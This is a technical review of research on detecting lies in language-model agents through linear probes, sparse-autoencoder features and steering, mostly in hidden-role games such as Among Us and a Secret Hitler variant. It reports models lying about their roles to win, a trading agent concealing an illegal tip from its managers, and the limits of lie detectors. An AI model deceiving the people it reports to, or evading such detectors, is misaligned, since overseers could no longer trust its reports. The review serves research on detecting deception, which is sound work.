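The researchers repeated the training at all 40 layers. Probes trained on RepEng at most layers transferred to the other sets except TruthfulQA, so the good RepEng result at layer 20 wasn't due to a lucky choice of layer. Probes trained on some of the other sets depended more on the layer. For those sets, reporting only the layer that did best on the game would overstate how well the probe works on unfamiliar data, because nobody would know in advance which layer to use.

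They also tested the probes from each of the four training sets on all four datasets. Probes generally transferred, with somewhat lower scores than on the data they came from. Probes trained on the game also detected dishonesty in other data. This is evidence that they learned more than the game's vocabulary, since detecting words like "kill" and "vent" would not help with questions about Henry VIII.

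### Wrong answers that the probes miss

The one clear failure in the grid was on TruthfulQA, where probes trained on the other sets scored close to chance. They had to rank incorrect answers above correct ones, with no instruction to be honest or dishonest.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso argue that a false text is different from an intention to deceive, which could explain why a lie detector would miss plainly false answers, many of which Phi-4 probably knows are false. When researchers supply a wrong answer, the model reads it but isn't trying to mislead anyone, and it will still try to be truthful in whatever it writes next. Its activations might at best carry a signal that the text so far seems incorrect, which is different from the instructed dishonesty the probe was trained to detect.

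The researchers tested this by giving Phi-4 the beginnings of incorrect TruthfulQA answers and letting it write 30 more tokens. One incorrect answer is that if you cross your eyes for too long, they will get stuck that way. Phi-4 instead wrote that they will get tired and sore. Another is that it is illegal to drive without shoes in Texas, and Phi-4 wrote that it is illegal to drive without a valid licence. They conclude that the model tends to continue truthfully despite the incorrect start.

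The six printed examples support this less well than they seem to. In five of them, Phi-4's text departs from the incorrect answer before reaching the false part. For example, "It is not legal to drive without" isn't false yet, so a truthful ending doesn't show how the model behaves after it has apparently told a falsehood. The sixth, about Henry VIII, starts with the false claim that he is holding a turkey leg in his portrait, and Phi-4 went on describing the portrait without correcting the mistake.

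Some of the continuations aren't truthful either. In one, Phi-4 wrongly wrote that US incomes are less unequal than those of 90% of countries. In another, it wrote that books by Joyce, Burroughs and Genet are still forbidden, then added that few books are officially banned today. The test shows that Phi-4 often avoids a popular misconception when it has the chance, but not what the model represents while it reads a completed false answer.

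The explanation fits the grid and could still be right. A less favourable explanation also fits, that the probes had learned to recognise instructions or talk about dishonesty, since TruthfulQA contains neither. Under either explanation, the probes don't detect falsehood itself.

This helps in catching lies, because an agent that honestly reports a stale memory, as Player 4 might have done when its notes still placed it in Medbay, would probably not set off the probe just by being wrong. It also limits what a high score can show about an impostor's beliefs. When the impostor says "I was in Medbay the whole time", a high score may mean that the model represents itself as being deceptive, but it doesn't show that the model still represents its real location, Electrical. A probe for that would need location labels.

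### Different directions with the same score

A linear probe's weights *w* define a direction in activation space, and its score depends on how far an activation lies along that direction. This seems to be the "deception direction" that researchers sometimes speak of, a term that implies honest and deceptive states differ along a single line. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested how stable the direction is by training probes on smaller and smaller parts of the same dataset.

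They compared the probes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

cos(*w*, *v*) = (*w* · *v*) / (|*w*| |*v*|),

where |*w*| is the length of *w*. As the training subsets shrank, the probes pointed in increasingly different directions. They nevertheless performed about equally well, both on their training examples and on the test set.

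An example with only two numbers per activation shows how this can happen. Suppose that honest examples all have activations near (0, 0) and dishonest ones near (1, 1). A probe with weights (1, 0) and constant −0.5 uses only the first number, and a probe with weights (0, 1) and the same constant uses only the second. Both classify every example correctly, even though the cosine similarity between their weights is 0. The difference between them appears only on a new kind of example, with an activation of (1, 0). The first probe gives it a 62% chance of being dishonest, while the second gives it 38%.

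With 5,120 numbers there is far more room for such alternatives. In a space that large, a linear probe can perfectly fit almost any labelling of a few hundred examples, so the training scores mean little. The test scores are more informative because they show that many different directions carry real information about the label. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso relate this to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which states that points in a space with many dimensions keep roughly the same distances from each other when projected into a much smaller one. If two groups of activations are far apart, many projections will keep them apart.

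Larger training sets made the probes more similar, presumably because more varied examples rule out more alternatives. In the two-number case, a few honest examples at (1, 0) would eliminate the first probe. But agreement among probes trained on one dataset shows only that they have converged on the direction that suits that dataset.

A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found *the* direction in which a model represents deception, or even that only one exists. Probes that score equally on familiar data may also disagree on new data, as the two probes above do. *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes* covers models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and reports mean AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.91 within a dataset but only 0.468 across datasets. The RepEng probe's success on Among Us is notable because such transfer isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show whether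 Phi-4 uses the probe's direction when deciding what to say.

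## Sparse-autoencoder features during lies

A linear probe learns its direction from labelled examples, so if the labels mostly track the player's role, the probe will detect the role rather than lying. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions, called features, without labels. If one feature were strongly active whenever an agent lies, it would be harder to dismiss as a product of the labelling. Researchers can also change that feature's strength and see whether the agent stops lying.

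Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found two sparse-autoencoder features that separated impostors from crewmates well in Among Us. DeLeeuw and colleagues found that features with "deception" in their labels mostly did not activate during lies. Neither group found a feature that reliably made the model honest.

### From activations to labelled features

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) gives the formula for rebuilding an activation vector *x* as

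*x* ≈ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ + *b*.

The directions *d*ᵢ have length 1, the strengths *f*ᵢ(*x*) are never negative, and *b* is a constant vector. The network's encoder computes the strengths from *x*. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and limits how many features are active at once.

Suppose *x* = (1.28, 1.54), *b* is zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild *x* exactly from (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths of 1.28 and 1.54. It could also use (0.6, 0.8) alone, with a strength of 2, which gives (1.2, 1.6). Training favours the second option, which uses fewer directions, if its error of (0.08, −0.06) is small enough. The language model still computes with the full *x*, so it can use information that no feature captures.

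After a sparse autoencoder is trained, a language model writes an auto-label for each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, and the label can mislead. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for the features of Google's Gemma 2 that differ most between sentences with and without the phrase "living room". One of the top eight was labeled as being about mentions of living rooms, but another was labeled as being about materials for scientific experiments. Either the second label was wrong or the feature had picked up a coincidental pattern in the training sentences.

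A researcher can use a single feature as a lie detector without further training. The feature has a strength on each token, and the researcher combines these strengths into one score for the whole reply, for instance by taking the average or the maximum. A dishonesty feature should score higher on lies than on true statements. For an honesty feature, the researcher reverses the sign of the score.

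### Ten features tested on Among Us

For this experiment, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso switched from Phi-4 to Llama 3.3 70B, using an SAE from Goodfire, an interpretability company. They ran the model on DishonestQA, the quiz questions with instructions to pretend to be honest or dishonest, and picked the features that differed most between the two conditions. They then tested how well each feature separated impostors from crewmates in the game:

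| Side in DishonestQA | Auto-label (most reworded) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Promoting and embodying honesty | 0.967 |
| Dishonest | Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Dishonest | Talk of manipulation, fraud or other deception | 0.675 |
| Dishonest | Deceptive claims in harmful content | 0.638 |
| Dishonest | Explaining that an assistant can't deceive | 0.526 |
| Honest | About to provide factual information | 0.500 |
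| Honest | Transparent about limitations and uncertainties | 0.500 |
| Honest | Epistemic humility on philosophical questions | 0.500 |
| Honest | Encouraging honesty when users want help with deception | 0.500 |
| Dishonest | Contexts of deception, lying or doubts about truthfulness | 0.182 |

As with the highest probe scores on Phi-4, these figures concern roles, so even the 0.967 doesn't show that a feature detects lying.

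It is also unclear what the best feature responded to, because the paper doesn't specify whether impostors or crewmates were the positive cases for the honesty features. If crewmates were, the feature was stronger on crewmates' turns, as its label suggests. If impostors were the positive cases in every row, the feature for promoting honesty was stronger on impostors' turns, which could happen if it responds to an agent thinking about how to look trustworthy.

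Four features have an AUROC of exactly 0.500, most likely because they never activated during the game. A feature with zero activation on every turn produces only ties, and AUROC counts each tie as half. The features' labels fit this explanation, since topics such as epistemic humility about philosophy rarely come up in Among Us.

The AUROC of 0.182 is more informative than 0.500, even though it is lower. A random impostor's turn outscored a random crewmate's turn only 18.2% of the time, so reversing the feature's sign gives an AUROC of 1 − 0.182 = 0.818, almost as good as the feature for acts of deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the feature that scored 0.182 may respond to analysing deception rather than committing it. Crewmates have to work out who is lying, so their turns would activate it more.

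Reversed signals also occur outside these games. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) report AUROCs mostly between 0.12 and 0.19 for probes on lies in which a model denies knowing how to do something hazardous. They interpret these scores as a reversed signal rather than no signal. But reversing the sign requires labelled examples from the new setting. A developer who trusted the auto-label of the 0.182 feature would have flagged mainly crewmates.

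Picking the best of the ten features after seeing the game results has a similar problem. Kantamneni and colleagues warn that choosing the best SAE-based detector by its test score can make SAEs seem to outperform simpler methods, because a developer wouldn't have that score when choosing. A developer who picked one of the ten features at random could expect an AUROC of 0.584, the average across them. It would be more sensible to pick the feature with the largest contrast on DishonestQA, but the paper doesn't identify it.

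Impostors' and crewmates' prompts differ in many ways, so some of the ten features were likely to separate the two roles even if they had nothing to do with deception. This is a bigger risk than random noise, which probably can't explain an AUROC of 0.967 across hundreds of games.

### Silent features in The Secret Agenda

DeLeeuw and colleagues tested a clearer lie. In their scripted version of Secret Hitler, the model plays the Fascist Leader. It has received the most nominations for president and wins the game if a majority of players votes to approve it. Another player asks whether it is a Fascist or a Liberal and says that silence will count as an admission. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them. The prompt opens with the instruction to "PLAY THIS GAME RUTHLESSLY TO WIN". It also includes the model's role, so a claim to be a Liberal contradicts information in the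 prompt.

All 38 models lied at least once, but each model had between 2 and 30 trials, so this is weak evidence of how often each one lies. A model that lied 10% of the time would have a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 trials. Grok 3 had the lowest reported rate, lying in 2 of 10 trials, although according to a note elsewhere in the paper, only two of its ten trials remained after an account was closed. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that, because of the opening instruction, they can't claim the models lied spontaneously.

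They then examined Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google released for its Gemma models. They had searched the auto-labels for words such as "deception", "manipulation" and "falsehood". Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active during the lies. Features for deception and betrayal, falsehoods in political speech, deception and manipulation, and misinformation in the news were silent in most examples. (An appendix says that two of these silent features were "consistently flagged", which may refer to the keyword search.)

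The secrecy feature isn't necessarily a lie detector either. The game is called Secret Agenda and its rules involve hidden roles and secret loyalties, so the feature might be just as active when a model truthfully admits to being the Fascist Leader. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report activation rates for honest speeches, which would be needed to rule this out.

If the other features respond to deception as a topic, it isn't surprising that they didn't activate. "I am a Liberal" is false only because of who is saying it, and it doesn't mention deception. In a variant with teams called Truthers and Liars, DeLeeuw and colleagues count Claude 3.7 Sonnet's statement that it was aligned with the Liars as an admission, but they count "I am a Liar" from a Qwen model as a lie, presumably because the two models were on different teams. To distinguish these cases, a feature would have to respond to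 the conflict between the statement and the assigned role.

### Insider trading

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the auto-labels. They wrote 149 prompts based on an earlier experiment in which a model acts as a stock trader and receives an illegal tip. They sorted the responses of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into those that made the trade, those that found a trade but didn't make it, and refusals, which included everything else. For each SAE feature, they calculated its average strength over the responses that traded and over the refusals, then ranked features by the absolute difference:

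|mean(trade) − mean(refusal)|.

The activations of the two groups formed visibly separate clusters when plotted, for features from both the 70B model and a smaller 8B model.

However, neither group consists of lies. Making an illegal trade is misconduct, but the deception in the original experiment came afterwards, when the model concealed the tip from its managers. The labels of the 8B model's top features were about quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades, none of which has to do with dishonesty. Responses that place an order contain order details, which refusals usually lack, so a reader could sort most of these responses from the text alone.

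The clusters are still useful evidence that SAE features can separate two kinds of behaviour, but they don't show that the method would separate a trader's lie to its manager from an honest report.

### Why one study found features and the other didn't

In the two game studies, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso chose features that had responded to a change between honest and dishonest instructions, whatever their labels, while DeLeeuw and colleagues chose features by searching the labels. A label can mention deception even if the feature never responds when the model itself deceives.

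They also measured different things. DeLeeuw and colleagues looked at whether a feature was active, while AUROC depends only on how the feature's values rank lies relative to true statements. A feature that is active on one lie in five and never on a true statement would seem dormant, but its AUROC would be 0.6 (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5), compared with 0.5 for guessing.

This can't explain the whole disagreement. If a feature is inactive on a share *q* of the turns it should score highly, its AUROC can't exceed 1 − *q*/2, because those turns can at best tie with the other role's turns. A feature with an AUROC of 0.967 must therefore be active on at least 93% of the turns of the role it scores higher, and the feature with an AUROC of 0.851 on at least 70%. So the best Among Us features were active on most of one role's turns, unlike the dormant features in Gemma.

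Some of the remaining difference could come from the models and SAE dictionaries. One study used Goodfire's features for Llama 3.3 70B, and the other used a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma 2. Two SAEs can divide the same information among their features differently.

The text also differed. An impostor's written plan in Among Us often mentions killing or avoiding suspicion, and a feature for acts of deception could activate on that plan but not on the lie that follows. The Secret Agenda speech may come with no written plan.

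A direct test would measure the Among Us features on Secret Agenda speeches. DeLeeuw and colleagues used the same Llama model and Goodfire features in their steering experiments but give detailed activation results only for Gemma. Until someone runs this test with honest speeches as a control, the most reasonable reading is that some features separate the roles in Among Us and that a feature's label is a poor guide to whether it will detect a lie.

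### Steering the liar

Detection and control can come apart, so both groups also tried changing the features. The simplest form of steering is

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*,

where *h* is the original activation, *d* is the feature's direction and α is the dose. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α suppresses it.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tried several features and doses on Llama 3.3 impostors. Small doses didn't change how the impostors played, and large doses made the output incoherent. In the example they print, the feature made the agent talk about honesty instead of playing honestly. The agent calls itself "an honest and honest response" and gives as its action "HONESTY IS THE BEST POLY", which isn't a legal move.

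DeLeeuw and colleagues tested more than 100 hand-picked features on Llama 3.3 in a version of their game that replaced political parties with Snails and Slugs. Goodfire's controls ran from −1 (full suppression) to +1. The Slug leader kept claiming "I am a Snail" when they suppressed features with deception in their labels. It also lied whether they set the feature for tactical deception and misdirection to −1 or +1. By contrast, the model stopped mentioning bananas when they suppressed a feature for bananas.

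An appendix describes three partial exceptions:

- Fully suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but the model became barely coherent.

- Maximising a feature for articles and linking words in formal declarations produced guilty admissions that sounded like public apologies.

- Maximising a feature for people falling for deception made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't.

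The effect of the linking-words feature is hard to explain if the labels are accurate. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how many times they ran each setting, so it is hard to know how reliable the exceptions are.

### What a failed intervention shows

DeLeeuw and colleagues lean towards the conclusion that the labels are wrong. But suppressing an accurately labelled feature could also fail to stop a lie if the feature was already inactive. Removing a feature completely means subtracting its strength times its direction, *h*′ = *h* − *f*(*h*)*d*, which leaves the activation unchanged when *f*(*h*) is zero. Subtracting a larger fixed amount would change the activation, but might push it into a region that the model never normally reaches, which could explain some of the gibberish.

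Several features may also carry the same information, so the others can still produce the lie when one is removed. The model can use the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't capture, too. The result from suppressing three features at once is weak evidence for redundancy among features, but the model was so badly damaged that it might have failed to lie because it was failing at everything.

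Alternatively, the feature may respond to deception without helping to cause it. Such a feature could have a high AUROC and still be useless for steering. The Among Us results fit this explanation, but they fit redundancy equally well.

The banana comparison doesn't distinguish these explanations. Stopping a model from mentioning bananas only requires making a few words less likely, while stopping the Slug leader from lying requires making it say "Slug", which loses the game, instead of "Snail". A fairer comparison would test whether suppressing the deception feature stops the model from *talking about* deception. If it did, the label would accurately describe a topic.

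Some evidence suggests that these features affect more than vocabulary. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) steered a group of Goodfire features on the same Llama model, including features with the same labels as the 0.851 feature from Among Us and the tactical-deception feature from Secret Agenda. The model's truthfulness score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, was 0.44 when they suppressed random combinations of these features and 0.20 when they amplified them. There is no unsteered score for comparison, so suppression may have made the answers more truthful, or amplification may just have damaged them. Repeating a misconception is also different from lying about a role to win a game.

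Steering features with other kinds of labels has sometimes reversed a false claim. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe a conversation in which Claude 3 Sonnet claims to have forgotten a word, which its architecture doesn't allow. When they set a feature for inner conflict to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. Strengthening a feature for openness and honesty also worked. This is a single conversation, but it shows that steering can make a model withdraw a falsehood and remain coherent. They found the inner-conflict feature by looking at which features were active just before the false claim, which may be a better method than searching labels for "deception".

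Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, went further and kept only features that changed the behaviour. They used a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but reproduces what part of a layer computes instead of rebuilding an activation. They gave Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it. When they suppressed the ten most common of the selected features, the model revealed the word in every case where it had been withholding it.

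They call this withholding deception, but the model was following an instruction and could do so without saying anything false. Disruption of the model could also explain part of the result. When they strengthened the same ten features, the model also revealed half of the withheld words, the opposite of what strengthening concealment features should do. Their control groups contained other features from their list of deception features, so the experiment doesn't show what an equally strong push along unrelated directions would have done.

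We can't tell from the failed interventions whether the Slug leader still represents its true role while it claims to be a Snail, because none of the game experiments tested a feature for the role itself. The model could represent its role accurately even if a feature for deception were absent, mislabelled or irrelevant.

### Sparse features against dense activations

SAE features might make better inputs for a deception detector than the raw activations. The encoder computes the features from the activation, so they can't contain any information that the activation lacks. But they might separate deception from other concepts, so that a probe can find it more easily and learns fewer accidental patterns.

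Moustafa and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-27B in July 2026. They trained the same types of probe on dense activations from layer 31 of 46 and on features from an SAE at that layer, with a dictionary of 131,072 features. The training examples included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They tested the probes on four sets of lies from a benchmark called Liars' Bench, with these AUROCs for logistic regression:

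| Lies in the test set | Dense | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The SAE features did no better on any set. The differences are small, and Moustafa and colleagues didn't test them for statistical significance, so the two inputs seem to have performed about equally.

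Both the dense activations and the SAE features also contained more information than these probes used. When Moustafa and colleagues asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive and trained a new probe on half of each test set, the AUROC on the other half ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 for both. The SAE kept most of the signal but didn't make it easier to detect with probes trained on other kinds of lies.

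Kantamneni and colleagues had already found much the same on 113 classification tasks, most of them unrelated to deception. They tested whether adding SAE-based probes to a set of standard methods improved results when the best method for each task was chosen on validation data. With plenty of training data, the SAE-based probe scored best on validation data for 14 tasks, but adding it slightly lowered the average test score. Adding it didn't help on average when examples were scarce or one class was rare, and the probe often did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts.

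Readable labels are still a reason to use SAEs, because they can show that a detector relies on the wrong thing, as the trading labels did in the insider-trading experiment. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in their datasets with simpler methods that didn't use an SAE.

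## Beliefs about facts the agent must infer

The Slug leader's prompt named its team, so even decoding the team perfectly from the model's activations might only show that the model had kept a copy of the prompt. Copying can't explain such a result when the prompt doesn't contain the fact and the agent must infer it from other players' behaviour. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested this case in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* using The Chameleon, a game where most players must infer who the chameleon is and the chameleon must infer the secret word.

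The chameleon's identity could be recovered more accurately from the models' activations than from their answers to a direct question. The gap suggests that the models had information they didn't report, but it isn't evidence of lying, because they had no reason to lie in those answers.

### Reading the chameleon's identity

Four agents played each game, using Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B or gpt-oss 20B, all open-weight models. In one example, the secret word is "industrial revolution" and the clues are "Factory", "Innovation", "Steam" and "Coal". A player who knew the word could have given any of these clues, so the chameleon, who doesn't know it, is hard to spot.

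Sobotka and colleagues saved the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its next action, and trained a linear probe on them to predict which player was the chameleon. They used 65% of 1,168 games for training and 15% for choosing the layer and other settings, then tested the probe on the remaining 230 or so games.

The model's stated belief is the answer it gave when shown the same game history and asked who it thought the chameleon was. In the printed example, it answers "2". The other players never saw these answers, and the agents who gave them were not the chameleon, so they had no reason to lie.

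The probe was more accurate than the stated answers. It was also substantially more accurate than always naming the most common position or guessing at random, which is right 25% of the time with four players. A stricter baseline would be 33%, because a player who knows it isn't the chameleon can rule itself out without using any clues. Sobotka and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't give the numbers.

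The result also held in a version of the game about four analysts at an investment firm, one of whom secretly works for a rival. This makes it less likely that the models were relying on text about The Chameleon in their training data.

Two other kinds of game, matrix games and a version of Kuhn poker, served as comparisons. In the matrix games, two players repeatedly choose between actions A and B, and a table gives the payoffs. The model has to infer its opponent's strategy or find the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In Kuhn poker, a simplified card game, it has to infer an opponent's card. Across the three kinds of game, the probes were more accurate than the model's stated answers on four of five tasks.

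The exception was the secret word. Sobotka and colleagues say they couldn't train an ordinary probe for this task because the words have no natural order, but player numbers have no meaningful order either. A better reason is that each category has its own 16 words, so a classifier trained on historical periods has no output for "Obama". They instead measured how closely the activations lined up with the model's own vectors for the candidate words, a cruder method that did worse than asking the model.

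Part of the gap on tasks other than the secret word, which was the exception, could come from the probes' training. The ordinary probes learned from hundreds of games labeled with the answers, while the models answered without any such training. Only in the secret word task did the internal method also have no training on answers, apart from the choice of layer, and there the models' stated answers did better. A researcher could test this explanation by showing the model some solved games before asking for its answer.

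The models also had to answer immediately, without reasoning first. Sobotka and colleagues asked the same questions of models whose activations they couldn't access, and the two that could reason first, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave much more accurate answers in almost all tasks. So a model may fail to report something because it needs a few more steps to turn scattered information into an answer.

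### Available information and belief

Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the estimate of a hidden fact that a linear probe can read from the activations that feed into the model's choice of action. They chose accuracy as the main test because a game has a known truth to check the estimate against. They stress that the definition doesn't assume that the model uses the estimate. An "internal belief" in this sense may therefore differ from what the model takes to be true.

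Suppose chameleons often play safe by repeating an earlier clue. A model could represent that Player 4 repeated "Steam" without treating the repetition as suspicious. A probe trained on about 760 solved games could still learn that repetition predicts the chameleon, and would then identify Player 4 correctly. The inference would have come from the probe's training, not from the model.

To test for this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of linear predictor on the raw game information, with no activations. Its inputs were the past actions and payoffs, the payoff table, the round number and, where relevant, the opponent's possible strategies. Unsurprisingly, the predictor estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe, since this mostly requires counting how often the opponent played A. For the Nash equilibrium and the opponent's type (which of two described opponents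 the model was facing), the raw-information predictor did no better than chance, while the probe did well.

This is good evidence that the model transforms the raw information into something more useful, but weaker evidence that it has drawn the conclusion. A large network combines its inputs in thousands of ways, and some combinations could happen to make the equilibrium easy to read. Repeating the test on an untrained network of the same size would help rule this out. The control also covers only the matrix games with Llama, so it doesn't show that any model combined the clues in The Chameleon.

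As a second check, Sobotka and colleagues measured how quickly a probe could learn the opponent's type, since a probe that had to learn the inference on its own would need many examples before it predicted well. They calculated how many bits it would take to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations and trains a probe on the labels as they arrive. The activations shortened this message by a factor of 1.85 at the best layer of Llama, but by a factor of only 1.20 for gpt-oss.

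Even a probe that passes all these checks has a more basic limitation as a measure of belief, because beliefs can be false. If a model wrongly concludes from the vague clue "Innovation" that Player 2 is the chameleon, a probe that correctly detected this belief would lose accuracy. Training on the true answers would instead favour a probe that uses any other information in the activations that points to the real chameleon.

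In the matrix games, Sobotka and colleagues also trained probes to predict the model's own stated answer, and found it easier to decode than the truth. Activations can apparently contain both an accurate estimate and the less accurate answer the model would give if asked, and we can't tell from accuracy alone which of the two is the model's belief.

A probe could instead learn to predict what an ideal observer would believe given the same evidence. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses this target for sequences generated by a process with hidden states. An observer who sees only the sequence can't know the current state, but can assign a probability to each possible state. Linear probes decoded these probabilities from ordinary language models better than they decoded shuffled or random probabilities.

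This target is closer to belief because it includes the ideal observer's uncertainty and mistakes. But in one of the processes, the ideal belief and the ideal prediction of the next symbol contain the same information in linear form, so a linear probe could not show which of them the model represents.

The main danger in lie detection is flagging honest players as liars. Suppose a player accuses Player 2 while a truth-trained probe points to Player 3. If we treat the probe's output as the player's belief, the accusation looks like a lie. But the player might also name Player 2 when a researcher asks in private. The accusation is more plausibly a lie if it also differs from the private answer.

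### How well beliefs follow the evidence

An agent's representation of a hidden fact can also be wrong because the agent didn't respond properly to new evidence. Sobotka and colleagues measured this with the Bayesian coherence coefficient, which compares changes in a model's beliefs with the changes that Bayes' rule requires.

Let *z* and *z*′ be two hypotheses, such as "Player 2 is the chameleon" and "Player 3 is the chameleon", and let *b*ₜ be the belief after turn *t*. The observed change in log odds is

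Δₜ = log[*b*ₜ(*z*) / *b*ₜ(*z*′)] − log[*b*ₜ₋₁(*z*) / *b*ₜ₋₁(*z*′)].

Under Bayes' rule, this should equal

Λₜ = log[*P*(clue | *z*) / *P*(clue | *z*′)],

where both probabilities also take the earlier clues into account. The coefficient is the correlation between Δₜ and Λₜ over many games and pairs of hypotheses.

Suppose the model gives each of the four players a 25% chance of being the chameleon. Player 2 then gives a clue that a chameleon would choose 6% of the time and a player who knows the secret word would choose 2% of the time. The ideal change in the log odds of Player 2 against Player 3 is ln(0.06 / 0.02) ≈ 1.10. A perfect reasoner would now give Player 2 a 50% chance and Player 3 about 17%.

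If the probe reads 30% and 20% instead, the observed change is log(0.30 / 0.20) − log(0.25 / 0.25) ≈ 0.41. The belief has moved in the right direction but only 37% as far as it should have. If every belief moved 37% of the ideal distance, the coefficient would still be 1, because correlation does not depend on scale. Sobotka and colleagues therefore also report the slope of the line relating observed to ideal changes, which would be 0.37.

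Internal beliefs were more coherent than stated ones early in the games, but they quickly became less coherent. Their coefficient fell below half its initial value by turn 3 in The Chameleon and poker, and by round 10 in the matrix games. The slopes fell too; in the matrix games, Llama's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount at first and by too little later.

The result for The Chameleon calls for some caution because nobody knows exactly how likely a chameleon is to say "Innovation". Sobotka and colleagues instead used the language model's own word probabilities, once assuming the speaker was the chameleon and once assuming they weren't. Later clues may also be less informative, and if the ideal changes are all close to zero, small errors will dominate the correlation even if the model reasons as well as before.

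Neither problem affects the matrix games, where the prompt gives the probabilities and each round is about as informative as the last because the opponent's strategy never changes. Stated beliefs, which don't depend on a probe, also became less coherent over time, so a faulty probe can't be the whole explanation.

Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, found a related weakness in Llama 3.1 70B's stated beliefs about poker hands. Across 1,084 answers, the model's stated beliefs were closer to an estimate based on the cards alone than to one that also used the opponent's actions. The difference was small, but it suggests that the model learns too little from how others behave, which is most of the evidence in a hidden-role game.

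Inferences that combine several facts are also less reliable. When a model had to match its opponent's actions to one of two described strategies, probes on the larger models identified the right strategy more than 75% of the time. When each opponent had one strategy for blue rounds and another for red rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. A more flexible, nonlinear probe showed the same decline, so the information probably wasn't just encoded in a form that linear probes can't read. Deciding who the impostor is can also require combining facts, such as linking a body in Electrical to two contradictory alibis.

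An honest agent can still hold a false belief about another player's role late in a game. If it accuses the wrong player, a researcher who compares the accusation with the true roles will find it false, and one who reads the agent's activations may find the same false belief there.

### Pushing beliefs to change actions

Sobotka and colleagues steered the models to test whether they act on the information that the probes found. The researchers generally did this by adding a probe's weights, multiplied by up to 20, to the model's activations. In poker, for example, they pushed the model towards believing that an opponent held a higher card.

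They then compared the model's choices under steering with its choices in a matching game where the opponent held a higher card. Steering succeeded if it moved the probabilities of the model's actions closer to those in the matching game. Suppose the model normally bets 50% of the time and would bet 20% against the higher card. A drop to 45% counts as a success, and so does a drop to 20%. Random changes should succeed about half the time.

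In the matrix games, steering succeeded in around 70% of trials. In poker, steering gpt-oss succeeded only about as often as expected by chance. In The Chameleon, models were steered towards different secret words rather than different suspects, so the experiment didn't test their beliefs about who the chameleon was. The paper describes the effects across the three games as consistent but limited.

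Sobotka and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may hold an accurate belief but be bad at turning it into a good action. Or its action may depend on a richer representation, spread over many directions, and the probe found only part of it. They argue that both count as a failure to use available information, because every later component of the model starts by applying a linear map to the activations and so could have extracted the same information as the probe.

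This is a reasonable position for studying poor play, but the two explanations imply different things about what the model believes. If the action depends on a different representation, that representation is a better candidate for the model's belief, and the probe has found accurate information that the model mostly doesn't use. As with the failed attempts to steer deception features, we can't tell from the weak effect which explanation is right.

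Some of the failures come from a preference for the letter A. When Llama's internal belief implied that action A was best, it often chose A with a probability above 0.9. When the belief implied B, the probability of choosing B was much lower and varied widely. Llama still preferred the letter A when the researchers swapped the order of the actions. Because such a preference can make an agent act against its belief, its actions are an unreliable guide to what it believes.

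Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt affected the models' actions more than leaving it in the activations, but didn't consistently earn them more points. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, found a similar pattern in Werewolf, where a separate program estimated each player's role and gave the agents the probabilities. The good side's win rate rose from 20.5% to 39.0% over 200 paired games, yet the measured consistency between the agents' actions and these estimates was only about 0.21. Giving the estimates to the werewolves alone helped the good side more than giving them to the good side alone. Gao and colleagues do not establish the mechanism.

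### A direction for how much to reveal

In an earlier study of The Chameleon, Karabag and colleagues found that steering had a clearer effect, but the effect was on how much a player gives away when it speaks, not on what it believes about a hidden fact.

The study began with a failure in play. With four players and 16 possible words, GPT-5 agents correctly identified a GPT-5 chameleon in 64% of games, but they won none of them, because the chameleon could work out the secret word from their clues. They would have done better by ignoring the word. If everyone gives meaningless clues and votes for Player 1, they catch the chameleon a quarter of the time, and the chameleon then guesses wrongly 15 times out of 16:

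1/4 × 15/16 ≈ 23%.

Karabag and colleagues then told players running on the open models to conceal more or less information, and compared the resulting activations. The instructed level of concealment appeared as a linear direction in the activations. Even the strongest instruction to conceal barely changed the players' results. But when the researchers removed the instruction and pushed the activations further along that direction, the chameleon guessed the secret word significantly less often and the other players won more games.

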